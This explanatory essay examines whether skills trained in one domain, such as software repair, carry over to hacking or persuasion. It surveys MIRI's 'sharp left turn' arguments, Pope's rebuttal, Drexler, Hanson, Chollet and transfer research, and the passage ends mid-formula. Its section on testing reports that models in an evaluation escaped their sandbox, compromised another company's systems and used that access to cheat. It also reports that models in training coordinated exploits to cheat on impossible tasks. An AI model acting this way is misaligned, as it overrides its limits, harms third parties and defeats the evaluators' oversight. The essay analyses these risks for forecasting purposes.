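# Predicting whether AI capabilities trained in one domain carry over to a dangerous one

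## What is being predicted, and what distance between domains means

An AI system trained on one kind of work can usually do other kinds as well. Forecasting this carry-over means judging beforehand how far it will extend, and in particular whether it will include dangerous capabilities. Suppose a company trains a language model to write and repair software, using many programming tasks but no exercises in breaking into computers. Before releasing the model, and preferably before paying for the training, the company has to judge whether the model is likely to also gain skill at hacking or at manipulating people.

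Developers face this problem in practice. In July 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, described its new Claude Opus 5 as "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" and said any hacking skill it had probably came from general gains in ability. The company still tested the model on cyber tasks, where it did better than the older Claude Opus 4.8 and worse than Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. Predicting the size of the gain over Opus 4.8 would have required some theory of how skill in one domain carries over to another.

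### The terms of the forecast

The tasks a developer trains a system on make up the source domain. The dangerous area whose capability someone wants to forecast is the target domain, here mainly offensive hacking or persuasion. Carry-over is competence in the target domain that comes from training in the source domain, and it contrasts with the effect of targeted training, which a developer aims at the target domain on purpose. In principle it is a simple difference:

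carry-over from *S* to *T* = *P*(*M* after training on *S*) − *P*(*M*)

Here *M* is a model, *S* the source domain, *T* the target domain and *P* the model's performance on tasks from *T*. The difference can be zero, or negative if training on one thing makes the model worse at another. The last term is hard to measure because it requires a copy of the same model without the training in question, which seldom exists outside deliberate experiments. Developers may change the data, the design and the amount of computation all at once between one commercial model and the next. Attributing a rise in hacking scores to "general capability gains" is therefore an inference, and Anthropic was right to qualify it with "likely".

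Two domains are separable if a system can be strong in one and weak in the other. When little capability carries over, training a system in only one of the domains is enough to achieve this. When a lot carries over, a developer would have to separate the domains deliberately, by keeping certain material out of the training or removing a skill afterwards. This might work, but it could weaken the rest of the system. We therefore can't tell from strong carry-over alone whether two domains are separable.

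All of this concerns capability, meaning what a system is able to do, rather than propensity, meaning what it tends to do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 series from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, makes the same distinction using the term misalignment, which it applies to behaviour that developers and users did not intend. A model that obediently helps a criminal is dangerous without being misaligned. A misaligned model may break rules because it is eager to be helpful, yet lack the skill to do much damage. The distinction matters to forecasters because tests can fail to separate capability from propensity. For example, a model that refuses to attack a test server gets the same score as one that is unable to.

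Predicting a capability is also a narrower task than predicting harm. CSIS counts a skill as a dangerous capability only if it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. For persuasion, it gives the example of propaganda, which AI can already produce in bulk, but political influence also requires an audience and a platform for reaching it. A forecast that a programming model will write persuasive text is therefore much weaker than a forecast that it will swing an election, and the two need different evidence.

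### Where the distance starts

A language model learns in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing, much of it from the web and some of it code. In post-training, the developer trains it further on chosen tasks, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or a judge scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

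The distance to a target domain depends on both stages of training. Judged by the second stage alone, in which the software company set only programming tasks, hacking looks close and persuasion far away. But the web text used in the first stage includes security textbooks, public reports of software flaws and working attack code, as well as advertising copy, sermons and negotiation manuals. A model that has learned to predict all that knows a fair amount about both target domains before its first programming exercise. The exercises may add the ability to use that knowledge, by running commands, reading the resulting errors and working on a problem for hours. If hacking skill then appears, much of it was learned from the web text rather than carried over from software repair. For the same reason, a developer's statement that it did no targeted training doesn't establish how much the model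 had read about the target domain.

A domain can be far from a model's training even if the web contains some text about it, because reading about a skill differs from practising it and the web covers some domains more than others. Post-training is also uneven. CSIS points out that developers favour skills whose results are relatively easy to check, above all coding, and that models can work directly with code repositories, terminals and networks. Forecasters therefore have to measure distance from training that combines broad but mostly passive exposure to nearly everything with intense practice in a few areas where a computer can check the answers.

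### Three meanings of distance

Domain distance is how unlike two domains are, and the phrase means little until somebody says unlike in what respect.

Most people judge the distance between domains by subject matter. Programming is near hacking because both concern computers, and far from persuasion, which concerns people. Much of the appeal of this approach is that anyone can sort tasks this way without seeing data or knowing how models work.

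A second meaning of distance is statistical. Machine learning researchers treat training examples as draws from a distribution, and call a test example in-distribution if it could have come from the same source and out-of-distribution if it could not. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay about whether good conduct (rather than skill) carries over to new situations, argues that this division is too coarse. Its example is a network that learns to recognise forks. A new fork of familiar design, seen from familiar angles, is technically out of distribution but easy to recognise. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from beneath a transparent table, is far out of distribution in several ways. A network trained on forks with three tines and with five may never have seen one with four, but its training examples lie on both sides of the gap. How far out an example lies, and in which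 direction, affects whether the network can handle it. Whether this distance can be measured in a way that predicts carry-over is a separate question.

Distance can also mean difference in the skills that tasks require, such as planning many steps ahead or keeping track of what another person believes. This kind of distance is the hardest of the three to observe, because tasks are not labelled with the skills they require, and two solvers may use different skills on the same task.

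A much-cited case from psychology shows that two tasks can be close in subject matter but far apart in terms of the skill a person has learned. A college student practised recalling strings of digits for more than a year, and his span rose from about seven to over seventy. His memory had not improved in general. He followed athletics and had learned to break the strings into running times. The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) recounts that when the experimenters gave him letters, his span was back to about seven. His method did not work on letters because they cannot be read as running times.

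Vulnerability discovery and exploit development are a similar pair within hacking. The first is finding a flaw in software, and the second is turning that flaw into working unauthorised access. An attacker needs both, and both may concern the same few lines of the same program. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, distinguishes them because they require different things: exploiting a known flaw may require finding the exact inputs that corrupt a computer's memory in a precise way. SecurityWeek reported, from Anthropic's account, that Opus 5 finds flaws at close to the rate of Mythos 5 but trails it considerably in exploiting them. That pattern could come from a gap in skill within a single subject, or exploit development could simply be harder. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

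### Near and far transfer

Psychologists have studied this problem for longer, under the name of transfer. Near transfer is carry-over to tasks that closely resemble the trained ones, and far transfer is carry-over to tasks that do not. *Brief Strategy Training in Aging* gives a clear example of near transfer, in which people who had practised matching names to faces became better at matching names to occupations.

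Beyond such easy cases, researchers use "near" and "far" inconsistently because of the ambiguity described above. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* defines near transfer by surface similarity between tasks, and far transfer by the lack of any obvious strategy that would work for both. *Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy*, a comparison of study methods, tested near transfer with cases that differed on the surface, in the patients' stories, but were solved by the same procedure. By that standard, a task can look quite unfamiliar and still be near, so two researchers could agree on every score from the same experiment and disagree on whether it showed far transfer.

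Barnett and Ceci, in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), blamed this kind of confusion for how little progress a century of research had made on whether far transfer occurs at all. Investigators had been comparing "apples and oranges". Barnett and Ceci proposed classifying each study along nine dimensions. Three describe the content, or what transfers: the learned skill, which may be a fixed procedure or a general principle; the expected change in performance, such as greater speed or a better approach; and the memory demands, meaning how much the learner must recall and recognise unprompted. The other six describe the context, or when and where the learner applies the skill. A rough application to the software company's model suggests that these six carry over to AI with some adjustment.

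| Context dimension | From software repair to hacking | From software repair to persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Near: both concern code and computer systems | Far: people, their beliefs and interests |
| Physical context | From a practice environment to a stranger's live network | From a practice environment to a conversation or a public platform |
| Temporal context | Matters little: a model's stored parameters do not fade while it waits | The same |
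| Functional context | From making a program work to making it fail usefully | From making a program work to changing a mind |
| Social context | From working alone to working against defenders | From working alone to answering a person who answers back |
| Modality | Largely unchanged: text and commands | Text, and possibly speech |

Hacking is the closer of the two in subject, but it also differs somewhat from the training domain on several other rows, so the table doesn't give a single figure for its distance. Barnett and Ceci reached a similar conclusion about people, that it is misguided to estimate one effect size for far transfer. They found substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but for many of the key questions nobody had tested the critical conditions.

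*Brief Strategy Training in Aging* summarizes the content side of Barnett and Ceci's taxonomy. They expected transfer to be most likely when it runs from a deep general principle to a specific task, when the two tasks have similar requirements, and when the learner needs to recall little to apply what was learned. *A Special Issue Introduction*, an overview of cognitive psychology for education, adds that a learner has to know when a piece of knowledge applies as well as how to apply it. A tester who tells a model which technique to try has already supplied the "when". A tester who gives no hint may record a failure where one hint would have produced a success, and an attacker could supply that hint. The taxonomy comes from research on people, who don't start by learning from a large part of the web as language models do, so it is more useful for choosing questions about a model than for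 predicting the answers.

### Two routes to a new capability

In his 2020 work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), *AGI safety from first principles*, AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes two ways developers might build very capable systems. In the task-based approach, they train a system on each task they want it to do, much as engineers had to devise a particular way of applying electricity to each job. In the generalisation-based approach, they train it on some tasks and rely on it to do the rest with little or no further training. Ngo thought the task-based approach could achieve a lot, but he expected it to struggle with work such as a chief executive's, which draws on such a wide range of information that training for it directly would be very difficult.

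The route matters for dangerous capabilities because it affects whether developers can avoid them. If a system becomes good at hacking by the task-based route, a developer can prevent this by not training it to hack. If the skill comes from generalisation, holding back that training may achieve little, because the skill is a by-product of training that everyone wants. Present systems mix the two, with broad pretraining followed by intensive practice on selected tasks. The forecaster has to say which route a given target capability will take.

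### Why a forecast has to come before the test

Developers test their models, and should, but they also need forecasts, because a test requires a model that already exists and the test itself can go wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that models in an internal evaluation of hacking skill had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, as related by CSIS, the models used a previously unknown vulnerability and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. Deciding how securely to contain a model during a test requires a forecast, even if only an informal one, of what the model will be able to do.

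A model can also develop a dangerous capability before anyone tests for it. CSIS cites a timeline in which, some weeks before the attack, models still in training were given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. Nobody had instructed them to conduct cyber operations. A hacking test at the end of training would have come too late for that episode. Tests also miss capabilities because a model's score varies with the prompt, the tools, the time allowed and the user's skill. And some decisions must be made before there is a model to test. A laboratory that hopes to build a system strong in scientific research and weak in hacking has to commit money and staff on the assumption that such a system is possible.

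Predictions about carry-over depend on which of three views one holds. If competence is general, a system that grows strong across most fields should grow strong in the dangerous ones too, and distance between domains should matter little. If competence is local, skill should fade as tasks resemble the training less, so distance gives real protection. If carry-over follows shared skills, subject matter is a poor guide, and a model will improve at hacking or persuasion to the extent that these draw on skills its training exercised.

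## The view that competence is general and distance protects little

The best-known advocates of this view come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky defended it in written debates in late 2021, notably with Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, who were less pessimistic about AI. He put it most bluntly in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. He wrote that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because any method that drives red cars will also drive blue ones. He thought the same was true of problem-solving in general, and that the best methods for problems people want solved will also work on problems they would rather leave unsolved.

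In *A central AI alignment problem*, his colleague Nate Soares described how this might happen. In his scenario, a team builds an AI that generalises so far beyond its training that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less single-handedly, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats. Soares called this the "sharp left turn". He also made the separate claim that good behaviour would fail to generalise along with the capability.

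The car example can't support the view by itself, because a car's colour has no bearing on how to drive it, which makes the transfer about as near as it can be. Supporters of the view would also have to show that the subject of a task matters as little to a capable system as a car's colour does to a driver.

### From novel science to hacking and persuasion

The fullest account of the reasoning is by Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, which they wrote at MIRI while stressing that the views were their own. Their main concern is what goals such systems would have, and neither they nor Yudkowsky nor Soares set out a separate proof about hacking and persuasion. Combining their claims gives an argument in four steps:

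1. For the hardest useful tasks, such as novel science, nobody knows the procedure in advance. A system can succeed only by searching for plans that would work and revising them when they fail.
2. The machinery for this search (modelling the world, predicting what an action will lead to, looking for a way round an obstacle) does not depend on the subject.
3. Hacking and persuasion are further cases of finding actions that bring about an outcome. The outcome is access to a machine in one case and a change in somebody's beliefs or conduct in the other.
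4. A system good enough at novel science therefore has most of what it needs for both, and can learn the rest.

Barnett and Gillen define hard tasks as ones where very few of a vast number of possible action sequences succeed, the goal can only be stated as an outcome, and the obstacles are varied and new. Their standard example is curing cancer. They argue that a system can't do such work from stored solutions, because working out a response to every possible obstacle beforehand would take far too much computation, and some obstacles belong to classes that nobody foresaw. The system therefore has to search for a strategy when it meets the obstacle.

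The argument is convincing for tasks that hard, but it covers only those tasks. Barnett and Gillen accept that an AI can safely write relatively simple code without these abilities. Anyone who applies the argument to a model trained on office work or routine programming first has to show that the work was hard in Barnett and Gillen's sense.

It is also unclear whether search develops as a distinct mechanism. In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), Shah summarised Yudkowsky as holding that the deep learning systems of the time were long lists of shallow heuristics, which were unlikely to produce plans with a large effect on the world. (Yudkowsky asked him not to call this his "main argument", since he had fitted his answers to Ngo's questions.) Shah agreed that such plans need reasoning about consequences, but he expected the heuristics to become gradually less shallow until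 they amounted to that reasoning. He took Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change. If Shah is right, a system might for some years plan well in fields it has practised and badly elsewhere.

**Independence from subject.** Barnett and Gillen offer a formal definition of a goal that concerns only outcomes:

MI(*a*; *g* | *s*) ≤ ε

Here *a* is the system's early actions, *s* the relevant state of the world some time later, *g* whether the goal was met, and ε a small number. MI is mutual information, which measures how much an observer learns about one thing from knowing another. Once the observer knows the later state, knowing the early actions adds almost no information about whether the system met its goal. The formula contains nothing specific to a subject, so it applies equally well to winning a chess game, stealing a password and changing a vote. But a definition can apply to many subjects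 even when the mechanism behind success differs between them. Bicycles and aeroplanes both move people, but knowing how to build a bicycle is little help in building an aeroplane.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training produces one shared mechanism because it corrects errors in the same direction whatever the task. According to *AGI Ruin*, questions such as what the environment is like and which actions would change it have something close to a single answer, so a system with wrong beliefs makes wrong predictions, and training corrects the beliefs. Soares compares the result to a well that many kinds of training slide into, because they all teach the same lessons about thinking accurately. His example is arithmetic, which is the same whether people learn it by counting apples or sheep.

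The reasoning is plausible for habits of method, such as testing an assumption before building on it, because these are useful in nearly every domain. It is weaker for judgement about particular subjects. A model can learn about programming from programs that fail, but it is hard to see how those failures would correct its beliefs about what frightens a voter.

Ngo had a more basic complaint, which Shah and Yudkowsky reproduce. He doubted that Yudkowsky's notion of "consequentialism", meaning this kind of reasoning from outcomes back to actions, was defined well enough to predict anything, and compared it to George Soros's theory of reflexivity. He asked for impressive advance predictions in place of a full explanation. Yudkowsky answered that the notion was more like probability theory, which nobody expects to predict the existence of a planet, than like Newton's theory of gravity. He said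 the right question was how one knows that a real system comes close to the abstraction. This is a fair account of what kind of idea consequentialism is, but it doesn't give a forecaster a way to tell whether next year's model will be close enough.

Yudkowsky's list of what a dangerous system might be smart enough to do includes gaining unauthorised access to the internet, taking over other machines, and treating people as "manipulable machinery". Hacking fits well with Barnett and Gillen's description of much of engineering as a loop in which someone has an idea, builds a model to test the unknowns and refines the idea based on the results. An attacker likewise guesses at a flaw, runs the software and revises the guess.

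Persuasion fits this view less well, because the result may take weeks to appear and nobody can reset a listener and try again. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky points out that someone from the thirteenth century could study the design of an air conditioner and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because it relies on physics they have never heard of. By analogy, human minds are also poorly understood, as hypnosis and optical illusions suggest, so a superintelligence might win people over by means they couldn't follow even if they saw the plan. This is a reason to think that very powerful persuasion is possible. But engineers could not build air conditioners until somebody had worked out the physics, and a system trained on chemistry would similarly have to find out how minds work before it could exploit them.

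### Knowledge and practice

Two tasks may require all the same planning methods but different facts and practice. A chess program's method of looking ahead would work for many games, but much of its strength comes from judging which positions are good, and that judgement is specific to chess. Yudkowsky's example of AlphaZero, which surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, shows how fast a system can acquire a skill, but it isn't a case of carry-over because AlphaZero learned Go by playing Go.

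Barnett and Gillen accept that an AI can't be expected to write French or do differential calculus if it has never encountered them. But they argue that an AI doing novel science can't be given all the facts it needs beforehand, because people haven't discovered some of them yet. It has to notice what it doesn't know and then read the manual, run the experiment or develop the skill. They add that it will have to direct this learning itself, because having people direct it would be too inefficient. A system that can do this for a new branch of biology could presumably do it for network security.

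The reply is a good one, but it changes the forecast. The forecast is now that the system could become skilled at hacking if it had the time, the materials and some way to practise, not that it will be skilled on the day its training ends. These are easy to get for hacking, because a system can install a copy of a program on a machine it controls and attack it repeatedly. Practising persuasion on real people is slower and they may notice, although a model could practise on other models. Distance between domains would then delay the dangerous skills, some for much longer than others.

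The knowledge objection is weaker against a language model, whose pretraining data includes text about both targets, than it would be against a machine trained only on physics.

### The argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares cite human evolution, the only process known to have produced a general intelligence, as evidence that narrow training can produce general competence. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* defines general intelligence as whatever allows human brains to do astrophysics and category theory, even though evolution put "literally zero selection pressure" on either. Natural selection rewarded ancestral humans for surviving and reproducing, yet their descendants went to the Moon. Soares points out that this did not require many generations of selection against the worst rocket engineers.

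The analogy with human evolution has to support two conclusions. The first is that selecting for success at one set of tasks can produce competence at very distant ones. *AGI Ruin* explains this by "a relatively simple core structure" behind complicated minds, without which evolution would have produced only unrelated special-purpose skills. The second is that the change can be abrupt. Soares points out that humans, using machines, sharply outdid every other animal on measures such as airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity.

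The first conclusion needs narrowing, however closely evolution resembles AI training. A hunter-gatherer who had never studied physics would fail a physics exam. People can do physics because their brains can learn it, over years and with teachers, and learning physics does not make someone a good con artist. The human case shows that a mind shaped by one set of tasks may be able to learn almost anything. This is better support for Barnett and Gillen's claim about systems that teach themselves than for a forecast that skills will appear without being taught.

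### Pope's critique

The most detailed attack on the analogy is Pope (2023), *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which won first prize in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. Pope argues that humans leapt ahead because culture let part of each generation's learning survive, and that AI training has no counterpart to this change. Without culture, most of what an animal learns dies with it, and only small changes to the genes pass on.

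Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters the culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. A huge capacity for learning had been going to waste, and the leap came when humans found a way to keep what they learned. AI developers already put most of their computation into training one large model directly, so Pope sees no unused reserve, billions of times larger than what is in use, that a system could suddenly release.

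In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky had anticipated one such objection, that gradient descent (the method that adjusts a network's parameters during training) has less of an "information bottleneck" than evolution. A genome is small, which may have forced evolution to find a compact, general way of learning, whereas training can write many separate skills directly into a large network. He replied that critics were setting aside the only observed case of an optimisation process producing a general intelligence in favour of cases that had not produced one. But a single case can't show which of its features mattered. In a debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky also allowed that the shallow pattern-matching of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, was some evidence for a rival view he associated with "Dario", presumably Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic.

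Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, answered Pope with a counterfactual. Had civilisation taken millions of years of steady gains to develop, everyone would count that as evidence against sudden leaps in AI. The leap that did occur must then be evidence in favour. Pope's rejoinder, posted under the response, is easiest to follow as a piece of probability. Let *H* be the hypothesis that general features of optimisation cause sudden leaps:

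odds of *H* after seeing the human leap = odds of *H* before × *P*(leap | *H*) / *P*(leap | not *H*)

As Pope reads him, Soares takes the human leap to be nearly certain if *H* is true and nearly impossible if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is very large. Pope thinks culture made the leap nearly certain either way. On his view, the ratio is about 1, and observing the leap should not change our confidence in *H*.

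Both positions depend on how confident one is that culture completely explains the leap. Someone who is 80 percent confident of this and otherwise agrees with Soares gets a ratio of 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. At 50 percent confidence, the ratio is 2. Pope's title claims too much unless his account of prehistory is close to certain. It isn't, because many animals teach or imitate, and why humans passed on so much more is still disputed. But ratios of this size wouldn't change a sceptic's view much.

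Pope's remarks on breadth matter more for predicting carry-over than his remarks on speed. He argues that human ability became broad because people had more to learn from, above all through science, and concludes that we shouldn't expect AI systems to suddenly become more general without a matching extension of their training data. Mowshowitz objects that if people became general by building on one another's work, that is a reason to expect the same of AIs. Pope allows that progress could still be fast if AI systems speed up AI research or seek out new training data to gain a particular capability. The second route closely resembles the self-directed learning that Barnett and Gillen describe. A language model's training data also already covers security, rhetoric and nearly everything else, so even someone who accepts Pope's whole argument has little reason to rely on the distance between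 domains for protection.

### Is it culture that is powerful?

Soares reports a related objection from his critics, who argue that humans owe their power to culture itself and that nothing that grows up inside an existing culture can overtake it. Yudkowsky's own dating lends some support to the first claim. *AGI Ruin* places the beginning of farming about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year human ascent, with advanced technology later still. For most of that time, people with much the same brains did no physics because they lacked accumulated knowledge.

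Soares declined to argue the point, but it can be answered. Culture helps only a mind that can absorb it, and the same human brain can absorb metallurgy, law or music depending on where it grows up. The objection may undercut the claim that humans rose suddenly, but the human brain is still a general learner. In response to the claim that a culture cannot be overtaken from inside, Mowshowitz asks what would happen if an AI could do research at a human level, but at machine speed and in many parallel copies. A culture made up partly of such researchers could change much faster than the present one. But this concerns how quickly AI might advance, and has little bearing on whether training in one field produces skill in another.

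### What the view predicts

If this view is right, then among systems that can do original research, those best at research should also be best at hacking and persuasion. Claude Opus 5 improved at hacking without specific training, which fits this view but also fits any view that treats programming and hacking as closely related. Persuasion is a better test of this view because its subject matter is far from code.

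A more direct test follows from the reply about knowledge. Evaluators could give a strong research system a target domain it knows little about, along with the manuals, suitable tools and a few days. If its remaining failures come mostly from missing facts, and the gap closes quickly as it reads and practises, that supports the general view. If a system could do original science but stayed poor at hacking under those conditions, that would be strong evidence against the view. Testing the system on the first day would not distinguish the two cases.

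The view is compatible with carry-over arriving either gradually or at a threshold. Shared machinery could improve gradually, as Shah expects, and raise performance in every domain as it does. Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that systems begin to generalise far only once they pass some level of ability. Soares says a system needn't redesign itself for this to happen, since humans outstripped other animals without being able to rewire their own brains.

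A sudden jump in test scores would not confirm the threshold, because steady improvement can also produce one. Suppose an attack requires twenty steps in a row, each with the same independent chance of success. A system that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes about 1 percent of its attacks. At 90 percent it completes about 12 percent, and at 99 percent about 82 percent. A tester would have to score the steps separately to find out whether the underlying skill had jumped.

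Soares has said that a better technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might seeing AI systems pass certain levels of capability with no sharp turn. He didn't specify the levels, but hoped he would recognize them when he saw them. He also conceded that most of the advance evidence he expects is already in, so people who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until it is too late, which he called an inconvenient property of his model. If he is right about the threshold, forecasters can't use weak carry-over in today's systems to predict what a stronger one will do.

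## The view that competence is local and fades with distance

On this view, what looks like general ability is mostly a large collection of specific facts and skills, each useful for little beyond the work it came from. A model trained to repair software would improve at software, somewhat at related work and hardly at all at persuasion, even if nobody tried to limit the transfer.

Three people made most of the case for this view, each starting from a different question. Eric Drexler asked how engineers build products, the economist Robin Hanson asked where innovation comes from, and the AI researcher François Chollet asked how to test a machine for intelligence.

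### Drexler: many services in place of one system

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that very capable AI could be a collection of services rather than a single system that can do everything. Each service would perform a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing an aircraft part. When a customer wanted something that no existing service offered, a development service would build and test a new system for it, and that system would not itself need the ability to learn further skills. The collection could eventually do nearly any task, even if each service could do only a few.

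Drexler also distinguished learning from competence. A perfectly general learning algorithm could learn any skill but would not be guaranteed to learn any particular one, because time, information and computing power are limited. He added that optimising a system for one task tends to narrow it, since the developer has a reason to cut whatever uses resources without improving the results.

Translation was one of Drexler's main examples. He accepted that a first-rate translator might benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, chemistry and engineering. He thought good optimisation would direct all of that knowledge to translating. Perhaps it would, but the knowledge would still be in the system, and a little further training might turn it to another use. Drexler gives good reasons to think that a useful system need not be dangerous in other fields, but his model leaves open whether training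 in one field produces skill in another.

### Hanson: ability is mostly content

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008 and in person in 2011. Yudkowsky thought a single system might improve very fast. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people invent many technologies over decades and each invention makes others possible.

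This view rested on Hanson's belief that a mind's power comes mostly from its content, the huge number of things it knows and knows how to do, and much less from the general design that processes the content. He sympathised with Douglas Lenat, who thought AI programs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and whose Cyc project employed people to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. In a 2011 post Hanson made fun of the hope for a powerful theory of intelligence by imagining a theory of "betterness". Cars, songs and hospitals can all get better, but using one word for all these improvements doesn't mean that one discovery could bring them about.

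The argument requires the pieces of knowledge that make up a skill to be of roughly equal value. Suppose competent hacking takes 1,000 pieces, of which software repair teaches 300 and chemistry 10. If the pieces are about equal, mastering software repair takes a learner 30 percent of the way, and mastering chemistry 1 percent. But if ten of the pieces are general methods that make the other 990 quick to learn, a system that has those ten is much more than 1 percent of the way to competent hacking. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that such pieces exist. Hanson's 2019 post *How lumpy AI services?* discusses the closely related question of how much of AI progress comes in a few large lumps.

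### Chollet: skill that training data can buy

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) gives a reason to distrust forecasts based on high scores. A developer can get a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task by supplying enough training data or building the solution into the program. The score then reflects what the developer supplied and gives little idea of how the system would handle an unfamiliar task.

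Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns priors (what it starts with) and experience into skill at previously unknown tasks. Without its weighting terms, his formula comes to roughly this:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

The average covers tasks on which the system reaches a chosen level of skill. Two chess programs of equal strength can differ greatly in intelligence if one needed a million practice games and the other a thousand.

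He also distinguished degrees of generalisation:

- **None.** The system faces no uncertainty. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game is an example.
- **Local**, or robustness. The system handles new examples of a familiar task after seeing a dense sample of them, as when a network trained on many photographs of cats and dogs sorts new photographs.
- **Broad**, or flexibility. The system handles a wide category of tasks, including situations its developers didn't foresee. A household robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would qualify.
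- **Extreme.** The system handles entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with anything it has met. Chollet's only known examples were living things, above all humans.

In 2019 he placed most machine learning at the local level. If that still holds, a model's skills should carry over only to hacking tasks roughly similar to the hacking examples in its training data.

A forecaster can't simply put numbers into Chollet's formula, because it defines difficulty by the length of the shortest programs that solve a task, which no general procedure can compute. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) reasonably questions whether anybody has ever measured generalisation. Chollet needed a practical test, and the one he built has since supplied some of the best evidence both for and against his view.

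### What practice does for people

Long before that, psychologists had looked for far transfer in people. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet pooled many of these studies in meta-analyses, where an effect of 0.34 means the average trained child scored about a third of a standard deviation above the average untrained child.

Meta-analyses found that chess lessons improved children's school and cognitive skills with an effect size of 0.34 (2016), compared with 0.16 for music lessons (2017). Working-memory exercises had an effect size of 0.12 on children's other abilities (also 2017) and 0.46 on memory tasks like the trained ones. The apparent far transfer is weak, and even that may be overstated, because a child who starts chess lessons may also do better because the lessons are new and adults are paying attention. A study can allow for this with an active control group, whose members take up some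 other new activity. In the music and working-memory research, effects were smaller in better-designed studies. Few of the chess studies had an active control group.

In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala report a larger analysis that pooled 14 meta-analyses, with 21,968 participants, and also covered video games. Far transfer was negligible before any correction, and null once they controlled for placebo effects and publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successful results. Near transfer remained after they controlled for placebo effects.

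Barnett and Ceci warned against estimating one effect size for far transfer because conditions vary so much. For this kind of training, though, Gobet and Sala found little or no true variation between studies, so averaging probably hasn't obscured a group of programmes that work. The literature isn't unanimous. *Training Willpower* lists 16 meta-analyses, of which ten found significant near transfer and four found far transfer. But the term "far" has long been a problem, and here it includes improvement on mental control tasks that resemble the trained ones fairly closely.

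These results may not apply to machines. A child who takes up chess already has most of the general abilities she will use, and the lessons occupy a small part of her week. A language model starts with random parameters and acquires all its abilities through training. The human studies show that a modest amount of practice at one thing doesn't improve general ability in an already developed mind, but they didn't test what vast and varied practice would do for a system that starts with no abilities.

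They do undermine the intuition that hard mental work strengthens thinking in general, as exercise strengthens the heart. The difficulty of the mathematics a model is trained on is not a good enough reason to expect the model to become more persuasive. A better reason might be that the two tasks share identical elements, an old idea in psychology that leads to the third view.

### One model does what many services were to do

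The most obvious objection to Drexler is that the same model now translates, writes programs, drafts contracts and gives advice, instead of developers building a separate system for each service.

In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, written after the arrival of large language models, Drexler still proposed thinking of general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. The market has some division of labour. In November 2026 PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Meta had released Muse Ember, a cheap model for repetitive tasks, to be used while a larger model does the planning, and that OpenAI was offering a security model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to approved customers. But selling a model for one purpose doesn't show that it is incapable of others. Drexler's arrangement looks possible, and in places profitable, but most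 AI has not developed that way.

Hanson's record is mixed. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, one reader of the debate sided with Hanson on the importance of human content, because the systems driving the current excitement rely so heavily on imitating human experts. The same reader sided with Yudkowsky on reuse, because developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch, whereas Hanson's model predicts that they would pass knowledge from one system to another. Language models needed an enormous amount of content, as Hanson would expect, but he gave less reason to expect that one fairly simple learning procedure could absorb so much of it.

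Defenders of the local view can fairly reply that a model may be good at fifty kinds of work because its developer trained it on all fifty, without any skill carrying over from one to another. Testing for carry-over requires leaving one kind out of training, as controlled training experiments try to do. This reply makes the local view less reassuring, though, because a system trained on nearly everything can become dangerous even if all its skills are local.

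### The ARC-AGI record

Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of one grid changing into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule and requires only the basic ideas about objects, shapes and number that young children have. In 2020 the winning entry in a public contest solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search. In 2024 the top score was 53.5 percent, achieved by training a network further on each puzzle's examples. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, then made rapid progress where models that answer directly had failed.

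The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a very different third version in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes small games that come with no instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. For each level completed, the score depends on *h*, the number of actions a typical successful human needed, and *a*, the number the AI took:

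level score = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

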